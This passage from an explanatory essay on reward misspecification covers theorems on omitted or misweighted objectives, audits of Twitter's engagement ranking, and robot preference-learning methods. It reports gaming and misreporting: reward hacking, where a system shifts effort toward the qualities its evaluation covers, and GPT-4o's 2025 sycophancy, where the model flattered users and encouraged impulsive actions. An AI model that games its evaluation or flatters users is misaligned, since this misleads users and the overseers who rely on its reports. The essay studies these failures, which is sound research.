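| Spare resource used up | 3.74 | 3.74 | 6 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Best for the person | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Past the peak | 6.40 | 6.40 | 3 | 3 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The starting scores use 90 of the 100 units, so the system first uses the spare 10 to raise the rewarded objectives. After that, every gain in reward takes units from diversity and well-being. At first the person still benefits. Because the limit applies to squared scores, raising a score of s by one point takes roughly 2s units. With diversity at 6 and revenue at 3.74, giving up one point of diversity frees enough units for about 1.6 points of revenue. With diversity at 3 and revenue at 6.40, it frees enough for less than half a point.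 The system still makes this trade because it increases the reward.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem covers any continuous reward that leaves out at least one attribute and increases with each attribute it includes. If the optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute must be at its minimum there. To see why, suppose an omitted attribute, such as well-being, were still above its minimum. The system could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to increase revenue, which the reward includes. This would increase the reward, so the state could not have been final.

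Adding one more objective to the reward would still leave this person worse off than at the start. With any three of the four objectives rewarded equally, their utility ends at 17.3, down from 18.

### When the loss has no limit

The floor of zero limits the damage in this example, but some attributes can fall much further. Community well-being, for instance, can become worse than having no community if a platform turns its users against one another. The second theorem covers such cases. It concerns the set of states that are possible and give the person a utility of at least u:

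{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

Here U is utility, and C(s) ≤ 0 means that state s stays within the resource limit. Suppose that for every u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact, which means that it includes its own edges and doesn't stretch to infinity. Then the theorem guarantees that for any incomplete reward and any level u, however low, full optimisation brings utility down to u or below, provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough floor. If the set is not compact for some u, this guarantee fails.

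The proof of the forward direction starts with the set of all possible states whose utility is at least u. Because this set is compact, one of its states has the highest reward. From that state, the system can slightly lower an omitted attribute and use the freed resource to raise a rewarded one. The new state has a higher reward than any state in the set, so its utility must be below u. A system that keeps raising its reward will eventually exceed the highest reward in the set, and utility will then stay below u.

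For the reverse direction, suppose the set isn't compact for some u. Then some attribute can go to plus or minus infinity while utility stays at u or above. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct an incomplete reward that increases along such a path, so a system can keep optimising it indefinitely while utility keeps returning to at least u.

Two attributes are enough to show the difference. Let revenue and well-being add up to at most 10, let well-being go negative, and reward only revenue. Suppose first that each extra point of either attribute is worth half as much as the one before, as with

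U = −2^(−revenue) − 2^(−well-being)

Utility is about −0.06 at (5, 5), −1 at (10, 0), −32 at (15, −5) and −1,024 at (20, −10). If utility were instead revenue plus well-being, it would be 10 at all four points, and the omission would do no harm, because the person would always trade one attribute for the other at the same rate.

Few people would accept such an exchange without limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns guarantee compactness if the benefit per unit of resource falls towards zero as each attribute grows. The result also requires that utility and resource use are each sums over the attributes, and that the resources needed for an extra point of any attribute never approach zero.

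### When an omission does little harm

The theorems describe where optimisation ends but not how soon the harm begins. In the feed example, optimising the incomplete reward leaves the person better off than at the start until diversity and well-being have both fallen below about 2.3. By then the system has gained 90% of the available increase in reward.

Whether optimisation leaves a person worse off also depends on where they start. A person whose four scores all begin at 1 has a utility of 4, so even the final state, at 14.1, is a large improvement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that pushing the omitted attributes to their floors may even be optimal. Severe harm depends on those floors being low.

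The model also assumes that lowering any attribute always frees resources for the others, but real objectives sometimes rise and fall together. In the navigation robot's RoboTHOR tests, favouring speed reduced the safety penalty almost as much as favouring safety did. If the designers had left out the safety score, the robot might have been nearly as safe. Designers can't rely on this, though, because an overlap that holds for ordinary behaviour may disappear once a system finds unusual ways to raise its reward.

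Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study the benefit of stopping early in a more general setting. Their system maximises λ times its expected reward, minus a penalty for departing from a harmless baseline policy, so a smaller λ means weaker optimisation. They prove that even a reward with very little information about the person's wishes can improve on the baseline if λ is small enough. The only condition is that, among baseline policies that look equally good, some sometimes turn out better than others. This result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, shows that a suitable reward and λ exist, but not how to find them.

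They also prove a lower bound on how much information a fixed reward must contain if a highly capable system is to pursue it safely:

bits ≥ D/p, where D = v log₂(v/ε) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − ε))

Here v is the lowest value that counts as safe, and ε is roughly the value the system would achieve by maximising a reward unrelated to the person's wishes. p is the greatest chance, averaged over environments, that the system could bring about any single outcome if it tried. Dividing by p matters because a single safe outcome may be unattainable, so the reward must also identify many alternatives.

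Suppose v is 0.5, ε is 0.01 and p is one in a million. D is then about 2.3, so the reward needs at least 2.3 million bits. Each comparison supplies at most one bit, so no individual could answer enough questions, but a company with many users could collect the answers, which would fit in a file of about 300 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues regard the requirement as prohibitive because they are considering much more extreme numbers. In their example of a coding agent, an outcome is an entire record of future prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to describe.

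The proof also assumes that learning how good one outcome is gives no information about how good any other is. An extension of the proof lets the system generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but still not between groups. Reward models can learn from comparisons because people's preferences follow patterns, so the bound may overstate how much information is necessary. The bound also applies only to a reward that designers fix in advance.

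### Systems that partly care

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's system gives no weight to anything outside its reward, whereas a trained chatbot has usually learned some good habits that its evaluators don't check. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) models a system that divides limited effort among several qualities, only some of which the evaluation covers. A parameter λ measures how far the evaluation, rather than the designer's real aims, drives behaviour. The system gives each quality (1 − λ) times the designer's weight, plus λ times the evaluation's weight if the evaluation covers that quality.

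Suppose two qualities matter equally, the evaluation covers only one, and λ is 0.5. If the evaluation weights the covered quality correctly, the system acts on a weight of 1 for that quality and 0.5 for the other. When each quality is proportional to the square root of the effort put into it, the system splits its effort 80% to 20% in favour of the covered quality, instead of equally. The uncovered quality falls, but not to zero, and total value falls by only about 5%.

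Wang and Huang prove that some distortion of this kind is unavoidable whenever the evaluation is incomplete, λ is above zero and each quality has diminishing returns to effort. They connect this to a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that workers shift effort away from tasks that are hard to measure. Wang and Huang call the distortion structural rather than a correctable bug. It can't be eliminated under these conditions, but this example suggests that better coverage or a smaller λ can greatly reduce it.

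They expect the problem to grow as AI agents get more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If every pair matters, 10 tools produce at least 55 qualities to check and 20 tools produce at least 210. A team that checks 30 qualities in the smaller system and 60 in the larger one would see its coverage fall from 55% to 29%. This assumes that each interaction needs its own check, but a test of whether the whole task succeeded might cover many at once.

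### Wrong weights can be as bad as missing objectives

A reward can also include every objective and still combine them badly. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) examines when maximising a substitute for what people want becomes harmful. Neth objects that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only rewards that drop attributes entirely, according to *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026). Cross and colleagues therefore study rewards that rise with every attribute a person values but trade them off at the wrong rates.

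The feed example shows how the two kinds of error compare. If the reward is a weighted sum of the four scores, the final scores are proportional to the weights.

| Weights in the reward | Final scores | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 7.3, 5.5, 3.7, 1.8 | 18.3 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 6.9, 6.9, 1.7, 1.7 | 17.1 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 7.1, 7.1, 0, 0 | 14.1 |
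| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 10.0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 10.3 |

Moderately wrong weights cause little loss here, and a weight of just 0.1 on each omitted objective recovers about half the loss from leaving them out. But the reward in the last row does worse than the one that omits two objectives, even though it includes all four. Maximum likelihood could easily produce weights like that row's from a few comparisons.

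Cross and colleagues prove the general version for any bounded set of possible states. Some reward that includes every attribute will lead a powerful enough system to a utility of η or less if and only if the Pareto front contains a point with utility η or less. In their restaurant example, managers train an agent with a reward that rises with both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. That reward can still be highest where the agent serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is at its minimum.

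Cross and colleagues also show that a reward that agrees with people nearly everywhere can still cause harm when fully optimised. Suppose a railway agent controls two switches, and its reward matches the operators' values for three of the four settings but gives the highest score to the fourth, which makes two trains collide. An agent that fully optimises this reward will cause the crash. A reward model that ranks most pairs correctly could have the same flaw. However, they prove only that such rewards exist. They don't estimate how often training would produce one, and they describe one of their constructions as not particularly natural.

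### Twitter's ranking and what users said they wanted

Social media feeds already optimise incomplete rewards for millions of people. In April 2023, Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. None of these directly measures whether people are glad to have seen a post.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, audited this ranking with 806 users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets Twitter would have shown each person, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked about each tweet, including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

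The table shows how the engagement ranking differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Users wanted to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |

Users slightly preferred the engagement ranking overall, which fits the early part of the path in the feed example, where an incomplete reward still helps. For political tweets, however, they preferred chronological order. The political tweets the ranking chose were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24 standard deviations, and made readers feel worse about their political opponents. Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so time spent was a poor measure of what they wanted from political content.

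The comparison doesn't directly test Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems, because Milli and colleagues compared two rankings at one time and didn't observe what happened as Twitter optimised harder. Chronological order isn't a neutral baseline either, since people tend to follow accounts the algorithm has already shown them. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

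In an exploratory step, Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by their own answers. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it removed tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's political opponents stayed about the same. If hearing from opponents or treating them civilly matters, then stated preferences left something out too. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side.

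A larger experiment along these lines involved about 20 million posts over two months (Northwestern University, 2026). The researchers compared an engagement ranking and a chronological feed with a third feed that gave less prominence to toxic posts and very frequent posters, and more to constructive discussion. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before.

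A newer audit suggests that the weights within an engagement reward matter, as well as what the reward omits. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in September and October 2024. It compared how users ranked basic values, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values expressed in posts. The correlation was 0.302 for posts from accounts they followed, but −0.150 for the values that the algorithm promoted from among those posts.

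People's likes and reposts matched their stated values fairly well, but their replies didn't, perhaps because people often reply to argue. In code that Twitter published in 2023, the algorithm could weight a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Giving replies less weight might therefore bring the feed closer to users' values without any new measurement. Epstein and colleagues didn't test this, and their data on personal engagement covered only 961 actions by 149 people. In a replication, the correlation remained clearly negative for Democrats but was slightly positive for Republicans.

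### How an added signal made GPT-4o sycophantic

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training that combines several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. The update it discusses added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI trained one model for everyone, but adding a signal can weaken the influence of the others in any weighted sum, including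 one with per-user weights.

Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than an honest one on the primary signal and 0.6 higher on user ratings. With weights of 0.9 on the primary signal and 0.1 on ratings, flattery changes the total by −0.18 + 0.06 = −0.12, so training discourages it. If the weights become 0.7 and 0.3, the change is −0.14 + 0.18 = +0.04, so training encourages flattery even though the primary signal still penalises it and has more than twice the weight of the ratings.

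OpenAI's pre-release tests had a similar gap. Its small trial with real users relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so an answer that pleased people at the time would do well in both training and testing. None of the standard checks measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because the trial results were positive, and later called that decision wrong.

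OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It didn't publish the weights or show results with each change removed separately, so outsiders can't tell how much the new signal contributed. In an earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It also promised more personalisation, because one default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users. Personal weights alone would not have solved this problem, because a system that learned them from the same ratings would have given the most flattery to the users who enjoyed it most.

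### Limiting changes to everything else

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. One is to forbid the system from changing any attribute that the reward leaves out. The designers set the reward equal to the person's utility with those attributes held at their starting values. As long as they stay there, reward equals utility, so raising one raises the other. In the feed example, the system would use the spare 10 units and stop at a utility of 19.5. The person would miss a further half point of utility but avoid the fall to 14.1.

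The restriction does more harm when the starting state is bad. If the feed started at (6, 6, 1, 1), the system could raise the first two scores to 7 and reach a utility of 16, but it could never improve diversity or well-being.

It is harder to hold constant things that nobody has listed. Researchers have tried instead to limit a system's overall effect on the world. Such a limit could protect the vase that Alice forgot to mention to her robot. A platform could limit how far its ranking departs from chronological order, without measuring well-being. But a general limit would apply to removing abuse from a feed as well as to adding it, so it would also block some improvements.

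Designers can also limit how hard the system optimises. Marklund and colleagues mention two common methods, stopping training early and penalising a language model for moving far from its original behaviour. Cross and colleagues suggest quantilisers, which choose from a top fraction of actions, such as the best 10%, instead of always taking the one with the highest reward. Designers can use these methods without listing the omitted objectives, but they lose some of the benefit of optimising when the reward is right.

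### Revising the reward as the system works

The other remedy is to let the person check the world at regular intervals and then keep the reward, replace it or switch the system off. This can't guarantee a benefit if the system may behave in any way that raises its reward. In the worst case, the system could destroy a huge amount of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before the first check, so the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient system, which reduces an omitted attribute only as much as its gains in reward require.

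With an efficient system, the person should reward the attributes that currently bring the most utility per unit of resource. In the feed example, an objective with score s brings 1/(2s) per unit. At the start this is 0.17 for revenue and engagement quality and 0.08 for diversity and well-being, so the designers were right to reward the first two. That choice stops being right once all four scores reach 5. If the person checks late, when revenue is at 6 and diversity is at 3.74, utility has already fallen from 20 to 19.5. Rewarding diversity and well-being instead would then reverse the loss.

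Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a reward chosen this way raises utility as long as the world stays close to the state it was in when the person chose the reward. The person must therefore check often enough to keep up with the changes the system makes, and the system must not interfere with the checks. OpenAI was able to withdraw its GPT-4o update within days because the problem was obvious in early use. A harm such as growing emotional dependence on a chatbot might take months to become visible, so the company would have to release changes more slowly or look for earlier signs.

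Revision alone can also stop before reaching the best outcome. Suppose the scores are (3, 3, 3, 8), with a utility of 17, and the reward can include two objectives. The three lowest-scoring objectives tie for the greatest benefit, so there is no unique top pair and the guarantee doesn't apply.

Combining the two remedies solves this. At each step, the person rewards the most and least beneficial attributes and the system holds the others fixed. Balancing the first and last scores gives (6.4, 3, 3, 6.4), with a utility of 18.8. Balancing the first two then raises utility to 19.4 at (5, 5, 3, 6.4), and balancing the last two raises it to 20 at (5, 5, 5, 5). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure converges to the best possible outcome if each attribute has diminishing or constant returns and the resource limit has a suitable shape.

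The procedure works when a reward omits objectives because it has room for only a few at a time, but not when nobody can measure the missing objective, since every objective may have to be included in the reward at some point. The feed's designers left out community well-being because they couldn't measure it. Surveys can supply a rough substitute for some missing objectives. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop at which experts from seven platforms agreed that many companies already predict users' survey answers and use the predictions in their rankings. But people answer surveys far less often than they click, so their answers are harder to predict, and engagement still dominates.

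## Asking about objectives a user's teaching neglected

A system that works for one person can check which objectives that person's teaching has covered and ask about the rest, whereas a survey asks everyone the same questions. The check is difficult because an objective the person neglected to teach can end up with the same learned weight as one they don't care about.

### Three earlier ideas

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward a designer writes as evidence about what the designer wants, not as the goal itself. In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her test area has no lava, so she doesn't think to penalise it. A robot that treats her reward as the goal will drive through lava if that is the shortest way.

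Their method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the environment they have in mind:

P(written reward | true weights) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in that environment)

β represents how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible set of true weights. No route in Alice's test area crosses lava, so her reward is equally likely whatever the true lava weight is, and the robot stays as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

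The robot also needs a cautious way to act on that uncertainty. Suppose the lava weight could be −10, 0 or 10 with equal probability, and crossing the lava saves a few steps. The average weight is zero, so a robot that acts on the average would cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route that does best under the worst plausible weight, so it goes around. In their simulated grid worlds, this helped the robot avoid lava even when it had only raw sensor readings and no category for lava. But the same caution would keep the robot away from an unfamiliar pot of gold. The researchers expected follow-up questions to the designer to be key to solving this problem.

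Shah and colleagues look for evidence in how people have left their surroundings. Their program simulates what Alice might have done before the robot arrived, and favours the rewards that would most probably have led her to leave the room as it is. Suppose a walk through the room leaves the vase intact 99% of the time if Alice cares about it and 40% of the time if she doesn't. If the odds start even, finding the vase intact after one walk raises the probability that she cares to 71%, and after five walks to 99%. The 2020 paper *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* gives a similar example of an untrodden carpet beside a paved path. People have presumably avoided the carpet, so the robot should too.

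In small simulated rooms, Shah and colleagues' robot avoided breaking the vase without being told to. It also began harvesting apples after observing a basket that already held some. But it broke a vase that stood far from any route Alice would have taken, since that vase would have survived whether she cared about it or not. The robot spared this vase when it didn't know where Alice had started, because she would have passed it from some of the possible starting points. The method also needs a model of how the room changes and a list of objectives that already includes broken vases. When the inferred preferences conflict with an instruction, Shah and colleagues suggest that the robot could point out the conflict to Alice and ask her about it.

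A robot may also lack the relevant objective. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) look for signs of this in people's demonstrations and corrections. Most models fix in advance how consistently a person acts on their preferences, but here the robot estimates this along with the weights on its objectives. If someone keeps pushing its arm down towards the table and no weighting explains the pushes, its estimate of their consistency falls, which suggests that an objective is missing. The researchers acknowledge that a missing objective can still be mistaken for ordinary noise. This is more likely when the robot has many objectives, because some combination of them will fit almost any single correction.

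*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) adds a way to teach the missing objective. The person moves the robot arm from a position where the objective's score is high to one where it is low, for example from directly above a laptop to a comfortable distance away. Each position should score higher than every later one, so a path of 39 positions, the average in the paper's robot tests, provides 741 comparisons. A neural network learns the score from several such paths.

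Twelve people with technical backgrounds taught a simulated arm three objectives this way. The learned scores were far more accurate than untrained ones and not significantly less accurate than those an expert taught. But the researchers told participants which objectives to teach, and people may find it harder to identify missing objectives themselves. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, extended the method to robots that start with no objectives, and found that the benefits were less clear when novices taught them.

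### Spotting neglect in demonstrations

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues address objectives on the robot's list that a person's demonstrations neglected. Their coffee-carrying robot should keep the cup upright, stay close to the table, and keep away from a laptop and a person.

The program detects neglected objectives by how widely they vary between demonstrations, since objectives that people pursue consistently tend to vary little. What counts as wide variation depends on the objective, so the program first simulates demonstrators who pursue different combinations of objectives. It records how much each objective varies when a demonstrator pursues it and when they don't.

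Suppose the variation in laptop distance appears in 5% of the simulated sets in which the demonstrator pursued that objective and 40% of those in which they ignored it. Starting from even odds, the probability of neglect is 0.40/(0.40 + 0.05), or 89%. The program makes this calculation for every combination of objectives and selects the combination most likely to have been neglected.

Objectives that nobody cares about also vary widely, so a language model first removes any that a typical person wouldn't consider necessary for the task, such as the distance to an apple. The robot then names the neglected objective, here the laptop, and asks for demonstrations that focus on it. When it learns from both sets, it discounts the laptop in the original demonstrations and the other objectives in the new ones.

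The test would probably miss an objective that could not vary. If the laptop always stood at the far end of the table, its distance would change little whether or not the demonstrator paid attention to it. The robot might then assume that the demonstrator had taught this objective well.

In simulation, the robot started with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two objectives and could request up to five more. It generally learned the reward faster than a robot that asked about random objectives, including when the table held four irrelevant objects.

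Merker and colleagues then had 12 people teach a physical robot arm. Before asking for demonstrations, the robot either gave no guidance, showed the route it would currently take, or named the neglected objective. Naming the objective raised the reward score by 0.021 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score fell by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 when the robot showed its route.

Most of this small gain seems to come from how the program weighted the demonstrations. When Merker and colleagues weighted all the objectives equally in every demonstration, naming the objective lowered the score by 0.017, about as much as the other two conditions. When they applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Naming an objective may therefore help mainly by giving the program information about what the person was attending to.

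Participants followed the request but controlled the other objectives less tightly. When the robot asked about its distance from the person, its average distance from the laptop varied 3.4 times as much across participants as it did without guidance. Its distance from the person also varied more, because participants interpreted the request in two ways. Some showed the robot a safe working distance, while others moved it as far away as they could.

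Participants reported similar workloads in all three conditions. Five preferred the robot to name the objective, five preferred to see its route and two preferred no guidance. Participants who saw the route often misjudged which objective the robot had failed to learn, although some liked having a specific mistake to correct. The robot always named the right objective because the researchers supplied it, so the study didn't test whether the program could detect neglected objectives from real people's demonstrations.

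### From a diagnosis to a prior

Someone who struggled to demonstrate an objective once may struggle again. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues therefore have the robot generate two routes and ask which one the person prefers. The robot uses the same diagnosis to sort its objectives into three groups, then builds a different prior for each group. The numbers below are invented, and ± shows the robot's uncertainty.

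| Group | Example | Weight learned from demonstrations | Weight in the new prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well taught | Keeping the cup upright | 0.7 ± 0.1 | 0.7 ± 0.1 |
| Underspecified | Distance from the person | 0.1 ± 0.1 | Any possible value |
| Irrelevant | Distance from the apple | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 0 ± 0.1 |

Weights in this method can be negative, and their squares sum to at most one. A standard system would start from the third column, with high confidence that the robot's distance from the person hardly matters. It would have to use its first few questions to correct that mistake. It would also start with a false preference about the apple, which the demonstrations suggested by chance.

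To build the new prior, the program first summarises what it learned from the demonstrations as a bell-shaped distribution. For well-taught objectives, it keeps the average and the precision, which is one divided by the variance. For underspecified ones, it sets the precision to zero, so the prior favours no value. For irrelevant ones, it sets the average to zero and the precision to

c × (median precision of the well-taught weights)

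where c is the share of ten language-model answers that called the objective irrelevant. An uncertainty of ±0.1 corresponds to a precision of 100. If eight of the ten answers call the apple irrelevant, its precision is 80, which corresponds to about ±0.11.

The robot then picks the questions with the highest expected information gain. Most of its remaining uncertainty is about how much the distance from the person matters, so the most informative questions compare routes that differ in that distance.

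The robot can also tell the person which objective it is unsure about and ask them to focus on it. It interprets their answers with the version of the Bradley–Terry formula that multiplies each objective's weight by the attention the person gives it. The robot assumes the person attends equally to every objective unless it has named one, in which case it sets the attention to all the others to zero.

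Suppose route A stays further from the person but tilts the cup. If the user picks A after an explanation, the program learns that they value distance but doesn't conclude that they accept the tilt. However, the user may not follow the instruction. If they pick B because of the tilt, the program will treat the answer as evidence that they want the robot closer to the person.

### What the questions gained

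Merker and colleagues simulated two scenes, each with four relevant objectives and four irrelevant ones. They tested all 20 cases in which the demonstrations neglected one or two relevant objectives. On average, the new prior gave a reward score 13.0% higher than the standard method did after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions. In that case, the robot was carrying a utensil, and the demonstrations had neglected both its distance from a person and whether it pointed at them.

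A version that only pulled the irrelevant weights towards zero gained less, so much of the benefit seems to come from discarding misleading evidence about the neglected objectives. But when the program misclassified a well-taught objective as neglected, the robot lost a useful weight and started at a disadvantage until the person's answers replaced it. The simulated users also suited the method, because they neglected objectives completely and followed the explanations exactly.

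Merker and colleagues then tested the prior and the explanations on 12 people, who each used all four combinations. For each combination, they answered ten questions about a robot that had neglected the laptop and ten about one that had neglected the person.

| Condition | Improvement in reward over the first row (effect size) | Workload, 0–100 | Average preference rank, 1 = best |
|---|---|---|---|
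| Standard prior, no explanation | – | 24.7 | 2.75 |
| New prior only | 1.36 | 25.1 | 3.00 |
| Explanation only | 1.55 | 17.6 | 2.17 |
| Both | 5.84 | 17.2 | 2.08 |

The effect size is the average improvement divided by how much the improvement varied between participants. An effect size of 5.84 therefore means that using both helped very consistently, but not necessarily that the robot behaved nearly six times better. The prior and the explanations each had a significant effect, and each helped more when combined with the other. Partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1 and compares an effect with the variation left unexplained, was 0.92 for the prior, 0.87 for the explanations and 0.58 for their interaction.

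Part of this consistency comes from the design. Every participant started with the same simulated demonstrations, the robot always had the correct diagnosis, and the researchers told everyone which four objectives to pursue. The study shows that participants could convey assigned goals more efficiently, but it didn't test whether the robot could learn participants' own preferences.

Explanations made the questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer. They did not significantly change whether people felt the questions covered the important parts of the task, and the differences in preference rank could be due to chance. Participants rated the physical demand of answering questions at 3.8 out of 100, compared with 31.7 for people in the earlier study who had given demonstrations by moving the arm by hand. The difference in overall workload was smaller and not significant.

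Merker and colleagues also ran some of the learned routes on a physical robot arm carrying a knife through a kitchen. When the original teaching had neglected distance from a cat, the routes learned with the standard method still passed much closer to the cat after ten questions than those learned with the new prior.

### When one objective crowds out the others

In the simulations, the explanations also had a side effect. When the demonstrations had neglected only one objective, performance rose over the first few questions and then declined. The answers taught the robot about the named objective but not how to balance it against the others.

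Suppose the person's true weights are 0.8 for keeping the cup upright and 0.6 for distance from people. The robot starts with the correct weight on the cup and zero on distance. As the answers raise the distance weight towards 0.6, the robot improves. But if the distance weight rises to 0.9, the limit on the sum of squares leaves at most 0.44 for the cup. The robot would then accept a tilt that lowers the cup's score by 0.5 to raise the distance score by 0.4. This trade is worth +0.14 by the robot's weights but −0.16 by the person's.

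The estimated distance weight can be too high because the questions mostly establish that further away is better. An answer of "further" fits a large weight at least as well as a moderate one, so consistent answers can keep pushing the estimate up. With two neglected objectives, the explanations didn't help much but didn't cause this decline either, perhaps because the answers still showed how people balanced the two named objectives.

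In simulation, adding explanations to the standard prior eventually gave worse results than using that prior alone, but with human participants it gave better results. This is likely because simulated users can weigh every objective at once without help, while people find this difficult. The human study also stopped after ten questions per task, so it can't show whether the results would have declined later.

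Some participants noticed the problem themselves. One was unsure how much to prioritise the named objective over the others, and another liked balancing the objectives. Their concern is reasonable. The robot could have guessed without asking that most people would want hot coffee kept away from them, but it is harder to learn how much tilt a particular person would accept for another ten centimetres of distance.

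Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention as the robot learns. For example, the robot could ask a few questions about distance alone, then offer pairs in which more distance means a less steady cup. They leave this to future work because it is unclear when the robot should switch, or whether changing the instructions partway through would confuse people.

### Objectives missing from the list

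Both of Merker and colleagues' methods need a list of candidate objectives. Suppose the user also wants the robot not to carry coffee over a child's painting. If the list has no score for the painting, the program can't measure how much that score varies between demonstrations, so it won't ask about the painting. Avoiding the painting is then an omitted objective. If the painting lies next to the laptop, the robot may mistake the user's wish to avoid the painting for a wish to avoid the laptop.

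An unusual preference can be lost even when its objective is on the list. The language model is instructed to select the objectives a typical person would consider necessary and to exclude unclear cases. In the coffee scene, the researchers count the distance to a bowl as irrelevant, but one user's bowl might hold food for a guest with a milk allergy. The earlier method would drop this distance, while the later one would pull its weight towards zero. Ordinary comparisons could still raise that weight, but answers given after an explanation about the laptop could not, because the program treats those answers as if the user had ignored the bowl.

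Merker and colleagues propose that the robot could first ask whether an uncertain objective matters. The answer would show whether the user neglected the objective while teaching or doesn't care about it, but this would help with the bowl only if the robot asked before the language model's filter was applied.

The user can also name the missing objective. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, which edits a robot's list of objectives in response to spoken or typed corrections. If someone tells the robot not to spill coffee on their laptop, a language model checks whether the list already covers this. If not, it adds distance to the laptop and writes code to measure it. FLEX can then broaden the objective to cover all electronics and remove objectives that seem irrelevant.

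In seven simulated navigation scenarios, FLEX scored between 91% and 100% on a scale where 0% is the reward for the worst possible route and 100% is the reward for the best. A method that could only add objectives scored between 59% and 100%. Twelve people also corrected a simulated robot arm, and they rated FLEX significantly higher than the add-only method on task performance, understanding their intent and avoiding unintended consequences. The participants could see the ideal route beside the robot's current one, which made missing objectives easier to notice than they would be at home.

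FLEX also relies on a language model's common sense, which its developers acknowledge works for widely shared preferences but breaks down for personal or counterintuitive ones. A user could still state such a preference outright, but the model might generalise it wrongly or later remove it as irrelevant. FLEX uses corrections only to edit the list, so a request to stay even further from the laptop doesn't change the laptop's weight. It learns the weights from demonstrations, which can neglect a newly added objective like any other.

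## Unstated preferences in conversations with assistants

A robot that knows which objectives its user neglected to teach can ask about each of them, but a chat assistant usually has no list of missing objectives. It works from text, including the user's instructions, the conversation so far and any notes it has saved from earlier conversations. It still has to trade off objectives in every reply.

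### Trade-offs without weights

Users can personalise an assistant through its settings, for example by asking for a humorous tone, emojis or a nickname. The assistant can also pick up preferences from the conversation, and many keep a persistent memory, a store of facts and preferences that carries over between conversations. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple and now common design that puts the whole memory at the start of each new conversation. Other designs search the memory and add only the entries that seem related to the request.

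A note such as "likes jokes" names an objective, but not how much the user would give up for it. The model still has to make that trade-off when it writes a reply, because a joke may make the reply longer or less formal. If it keeps choosing jokes over brevity, the result is much the same as if humour had been given a high weight. However, nobody can read or adjust this implicit weight directly, and it may change with the wording of the note.

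A memory search can also retrieve the wrong objective. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for audio to help them sleep. The search finds that the user likes music with a strong rhythm, so the assistant recommends fast tracks.

### Inferring what users never said

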